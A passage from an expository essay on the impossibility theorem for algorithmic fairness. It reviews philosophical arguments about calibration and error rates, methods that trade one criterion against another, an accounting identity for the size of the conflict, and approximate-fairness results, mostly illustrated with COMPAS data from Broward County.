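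Long also considers a case in which being labelled high risk is a benefit, because a city gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, and some of them would be refused money that white defendants at the same risk received. Long does accept different thresholds where mistakes do more harm to one group, and thinks that pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities. In that case the harm justifies the different thresholds, and it has no fixed relation to the base rates.

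These arguments weaken the case for equal error rates, but they do less to show that calibration is a sufficient test. A score that gave every Black defendant in Broward County 51 percent and every white defendant 39 percent would be calibrated within groups, but it would judge people by race alone. In the abstract for a talk titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel grants the general point that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

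In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) defends the relevance of error rates. Hellman argues that predictive parity bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Error rates bear on that decision, because each cutoff balances jailing harmless people against releasing dangerous ones. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect biased data or the compounding of an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself, since the ratio also varies with the base rate. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the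 algorithm more accurate, which may mean letting it use race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) doubt that Hedden's coins can stand in for people. They note that one can establish a coin's bias by tossing it many times, while a defendant's risk has to be estimated from other people's records. They hold that judging someone on other people's data is at least to some degree wrong, so such predictions may have to meet further conditions, possibly including equal error rates. A second case in Hedden's paper weakens this reply. In it, a calibrated algorithm predicts whether real people will reoffend, and the people are assigned to rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, and again nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room.

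Hedden acknowledges, however, that race differs from a randomly assigned room because it affects which features people have and how they behave. The philosopher David Grant starts from this difference in an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia. Poor people who would never reoffend, he argues, often live in places and circumstances that predict reoffending, so they find it harder to show that they are safe. In Long's example, nothing about the second class makes a good paper look worse. If it did, a student would have a reason to prefer the other class. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude more broadly that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, and that the same is true of unequal error rates. An example in which one criterion matters therefore cannot show that fairness requires it for every use of a score.

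Hellman's Stanford Encyclopedia entry shows that the disagreement continued into 2025. (The entry wrongly defines the false positive rate by dividing by the number of people predicted to be positive. That gives one minus the positive predictive value, which would not conflict with predictive parity.) Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that care is unequal. Lily Hu instead disputes the case for calibration. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfectly accurate score can be calibrated for all of them, so a score calibrated by race need not mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. For example, Chouldechova's paper notes that early studies of the PCRA, a risk score for people under federal supervision after conviction, found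 it calibrated by race but not by gender.

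## How much the theorem rules out in practice

The theorem only rules out meeting all three conditions at once. A court or hospital that insists on calibration within groups can still ask for one of the two balance conditions. Pleiss and colleagues, including Kleinberg and Raghavan, worked out when this is possible and what the court or hospital has to give up.

### One balance condition at a time

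Pleiss and colleagues' method starts with the most accurate calibrated score available for each group. Suppose negatives average a higher score in group 1 than in group 2. Group 1's score is already the best available, so the method makes group 2's less accurate. It picks some members of group 2 at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because a random sample of a group contains positives at the group's base rate. Replacing more scores raises the average for group 2's negatives, and the method replaces enough to make the two groups match. The same procedure can balance the average scores of positives, or any weighted sum of the errors on negatives and positives. They prove that no other calibrated score meets the requirement with less error, and that only perfect prediction can meet two different requirements of this kind.

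Balancing the positives or the negatives can discard much of the information in the scores. In the two-group example, balancing the positives left everyone in group 1 with the same score. Balancing the negatives gives everyone in group 2 the same score, because the negatives of group 1 average 0.32, which is group 2's base rate. A weaker requirement discards less. It adds the average score of negatives to the amount by which the average score of positives falls below 1, and requires only that this total be the same in both groups. Withholding 26 percent of the scores in group 1 is enough to meet it.

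For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise the average scores of Black and white defendants who had no new arrest, and found that no calibrated score could do it, even with all information withheld. In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants with no new arrest average 0.48 if each defendant's risk label is replaced by the rearrest rate of the people in their group who received it. A calibrated score cannot give white defendants with no new arrest an average above their base rate of 0.39, which may be why the averages could not be equalised.

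Two other datasets gave milder results. When Pleiss and colleagues balanced income predictions for men and women in the positive class, the gap in the negative class widened. In predicting heart disease for middle-aged and older adults, they weighted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms, and the two groups' weighted error totals were already close. They still dislike their method because it harms one group without helping the other and chooses at random whose information counts. They would rather collect better data on the group with the larger errors.

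### Equal error rates at a cutoff

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same Broward County records in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. They require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the high-risk and low-risk labels that a cutoff produces. Unlike balance, which depends on everyone's exact score, error rates depend only on which side of the cutoff people fall.

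In the two-group example, a decision-maker could give the high-risk label to a random 68 percent of the people in group 1 who score 0.8. In group 2, the label could go to everyone who scores 0.8 and a random 8 percent of those who score 0.2. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of about 14 percent and a false negative rate of about 46 percent. The decision-maker could then replace each person's score with the share of positives among members of their group with the same label. The new scores are 0.80 and 0.35 in group 1, and 0.65 and 0.20 in group 2. They are calibrated within groups, and applying a single cutoff of 0.5 to both groups reproduces the equal-error labels.

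This does not contradict the theorem, because positives have an average score of 0.59 in group 1 and 0.44 in group 2. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's equation, because the label's predictive value is 80 percent in one group and 65 percent in the other. The change mainly makes the labels less accurate in group 1, where the false negative rate was previously 20 percent. The score also works only near the chosen cutoff. A judge who used 0.7 would label nobody in group 2 high risk. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar can make a score that works across a range of cutoffs, but it is less accurate and harder to find.

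Reich and Vijaykumar prove that high-risk and low-risk labels can come from applying a cutoff to a calibrated score exactly when, in each group, the share of positives is at least the cutoff among people labelled high risk and below it among people labelled low risk. Whether any labels with equal error rates meet this condition depends on the base rates, the cutoff and how informative the data are. COMPAS met it at a cutoff of 0.54, and their procedure removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

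In a second application they predicted which households would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility bills, and equalised only the share of reliable payers who would get a loan. With the most accurate score, a lender would approve 79.5 percent of reliable payers with higher education and 66.1 percent of those without. With the adjusted score, the lender would approve 72.7 percent of reliable payers in both groups, and its loss would rise by about 3 percent. Leaving sensitive information out of the data, a common alternative, lowered the approval rates to 60.3 and 51.8 percent and raised the loss by 14 percent.

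*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions whose labels are equally predictive in both groups, which is the standard that Northpointe defended. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in predictive value between the groups is at most twice the largest calibration error.

### How large the conflict is

Theorem 1.2 of the original paper bounds the conflict only loosely. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact equation for its size. It applies to any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that a fraction v of all the people given score v are positives, whatever happens within each group:

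weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0). The difference in group share is group 1's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives. Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores within each class, weighted by the class's share of the population times q(1 − q), where q is group 1's share of the class. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' shares of positives at each score, weighted the same way but with the people at that score in place of the class.

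To derive the equation, let Y be the outcome, Z the score, and G a variable that is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and it always splits into a part within categories and a part between them. Splitting the covariance of Y and G by score gives

Cov(Y, G) = C + Cov(Z, G),

where C is the weighted miscalibration. The last term contains Z because, with overall calibration, the average outcome at each score is the score itself. Splitting Cov(Z, G) by outcome gives

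Cov(Z, G) = B + Var(Y) · d · s,

where B is the weighted imbalance, d is the average score of all positives minus that of all negatives, and s is the difference in group share. Since Cov(Y, G) equals Var(Y) · s, combining the two lines gives

B + C = Var(Y) · (1 − d) · s.

If a score is calibrated overall, its variance is Var(Y) · d, and its mean squared error is the variance of the outcome, Var(Y), minus the variance of the score. The mean squared error is therefore Var(Y) · (1 − d).

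The theorem follows. A score that is calibrated within groups is also calibrated overall, and its C is zero. If it also meets both balance conditions, B is zero. Then either the mean squared error is zero, meaning prediction is perfect, or s is zero, which happens only when the base rates are equal.

The equation also shows how far a given score is from satisfying all three conditions. The table applies it to the two-group example and to ProPublica's counts. For ProPublica's counts, the table treats each COMPAS label as a score equal to the overall rearrest rate of the people who received it (62 percent for higher risk and 32 percent for low).

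| | Two-group example | COMPAS labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.160 | 0.226 |
| Difference in group share | 0.186 | 0.116 |
| Product | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Imbalance among positives | 0.0176 | 0.0062 |
| Imbalance among negatives | 0.0122 | 0.0085 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0116 |

By this measure, miscalibration makes up 44 percent of the total for the COMPAS labels. Two thirds of that miscalibration comes from the six-point gap in rearrest rates under the low-risk label. Setting each label's score separately for each group would remove the miscalibration but move almost the whole total into imbalance. Black defendants' scores would then average 0.105 higher than white defendants' among those with a new arrest, and 0.116 higher among those without one. If everyone received their group's base rate, both gaps would be 0.121, so at the accuracy of the COMPAS labels, a calibrated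 score is almost as unbalanced as one that uses only race.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side of their equation the "total unfairness budget" and conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, because a more accurate score has a smaller budget. That is true of the total, but the total can be small even when the gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions cancel and the weights make gaps that affect a small minority count for very little. If group 1 in the example were a hundred times larger, the gaps in average scores would be the same, but the total would fall from 0.030 to about 0.001.

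Their experiments used COMPAS and three other standard datasets, on income, credit and bank marketing. In the first experiment, they trained four kinds of model on more and more features. The measured totals stayed close to the predicted line and fell as accuracy rose. Since the equation follows from algebra, this mainly confirms that its terms can be estimated from ordinary samples. In the second, more informative experiment, they ran methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. Most also made predictions less accurate, which increased the total. On COMPAS, a penalty on imbalance among the positives reversed the direction of the imbalance among the negatives.

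Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one of Fairlearn's methods across eight evaluations, from credit to education. The method reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where it started large, and increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it started small. Narla did not measure calibration, so the results don't show how much the method worsened it.

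### Other outcomes and changing behaviour

The theorem assumes that the outcome is yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin show that it can fail when the outcome is a quantity, such as income. In their counterexample, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only available feature is whether a person's outcome is above one half, and the score is 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if not. Because the score takes only these two values, it predicts imperfectly. One group makes up 90 percent of the people above one half and 10 percent of those below, so its average outcome is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for the other group. Yet the score is calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same score.

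The conflict returns if a decision-maker turns this outcome into a yes-or-no question, such as whether it exceeds 0.75. The calibrated probabilities are then 0.5 for people with outcomes above one half and 0 for everyone else. Among people whose answer is no, the average probability is 0.41 in one group and 0.03 in the other. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility holds for quantities if one group's share of the population rises or falls steadily with the outcome, and if the average score of people with a given outcome changes no faster than the outcome itself. Their counterexample violates the condition on scores because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at one half. Predictions usually vary less than outcomes do, so the exception may be rare in practice.

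The theorem also treats base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour in response to a scoring rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes an earlier model by Jung and colleagues, in which people decide whether to obey the law partly because of how a classifier will treat them. If the evidence about individuals is equally informative in both groups, the rule that minimises crime has the same error rates in both. This is because the incentive to obey depends on how much obeying lowers a person's chance of being labelled an offender, which the group's base rate does not affect. The model does not also make the predictive values equal.

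### Approximate fairness

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They listed combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for two groups, in steps of one percentage point, and counted those that are arithmetically possible across a range of base rates. When they required each measure to be equal in both groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When they let each measure differ by up to 10 points, they found 199,314. When they allowed differences of up to 5 points, they still found many combinations for base rates up to 20 points apart, especially when both base rates were near 50 percent.

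They then looked for fair selections in five real datasets, covering exams in Ukraine, school results in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census data from the United States. For each outcome and each way of dividing people into groups, they asked whether one could select a given share of people, 70 percent of them true positives, so that all three measures stayed within 0.8 to 1.2 times those of a reference group. This was possible in 15 of the 32 cases however many people they selected, and in 14 more for only some selection sizes. But in 12 of those 15 cases the groups' base rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, so the theorem rules out little.

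Results varied in the harder cases. For long commutes, the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, and fair selections existed when choosing anywhere from 5 to 55 percent of people. For diabetes, with base rates of 90 percent for women and 45 percent for men, they existed only when choosing 5 to 10 percent. Three cases had no fair selections, including the Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates were only 6 points apart (4 percent for women and 11 percent for men). That gap is still large in proportion, since the rate for men was more than double the rate for women.

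These results show less than the paper's title suggests. The search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select, so it shows that fair selections exist but not that a model could find them from information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such models is a separate problem. They used ratios for the real datasets because a fixed tolerance would accept false positive rates of 0.2 and 4 percent as nearly equal. The same objection applies to their count of 199,314 combinations, which used a fixed tolerance.

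They also analyse a version with overall accuracy in place of predictive value. Its conditions can be met together, although they present it as a variation on the impossibility result. A classifier that is wrong about 20 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives in both groups is 80 percent accurate in both, whatever their base rates. Their formula for the share of possible error rates that count as fair therefore gives a high figure, 97 percent for base rates 12 points apart, as in Broward County, and a tolerance of 5 points.

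### Other criteria and longer lists

Calibration and balance are not the only criteria that conflict. Smola and Smola consider three common notions of fairness. Independence means that scores have the same distribution in both groups. Separation means that they have the same distribution in both groups within each outcome class, which is stricter than balance. Sufficiency means that a given score goes with the same share of positives in both groups, as it does under calibration. When base rates differ, any two of these notions conflict:

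- **Independence and sufficiency** cannot hold together, for much the same reason that calibration rules out statistical parity.
- **Independence and separation** leave only a useless score. Each group's scores are a mixture of those of its positives and its negatives. If different proportions of the same two ingredients give the same mixture, the ingredients must be identical, so the score carries no information about the outcome.
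- **Separation and sufficiency** require perfect prediction, by an argument close to the original proof.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) study the conflict between independence and separation for yes-or-no decisions in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. In one of their examples, 33 percent of experienced workers and 10 percent of young workers would repay a mortgage on time. A bank satisfies both criteria if it shortlists 30 percent of reliable applicants and 30 percent of unreliable applicants in each group, but this is no better than choosing at random. Many legal frameworks test for independence, meaning equal selection rates, because the test needs no data on outcomes. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on this test.

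Conditions that cannot all hold exactly can nearly hold with little loss, however. If error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates times the difference between the true positive rate (the share of positives labelled high risk) and the false positive rate. For Black defendants in Broward County, that difference was 27 points. A label with equal error rates and the same 27-point difference for both races would select Black and white defendants at rates only about 3 points apart. The actual selection rates were 24 points apart. In tests on COMPAS and two income datasets, Smola and Smola found that making error rates exactly equal lost no information in the group whose outcomes are harder to predict, but did lose information in the other group.

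They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each of their criteria compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of people the model selects. They represent the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model satisfies a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to that direction. A finite list covers only finitely many directions, so a model can satisfy every criterion on the list even when the groups differ. The arrow's own direction then gives another criterion, which the model violates. Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

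The proof treats any difference between the groups' data, even a difference in average age, as potential unfairness, so the violated criterion may be one that nobody has reason to care about. A few well-chosen criteria can also detect most of the difference. On the COMPAS data, the difference that the best two criteria missed was too small to measure.
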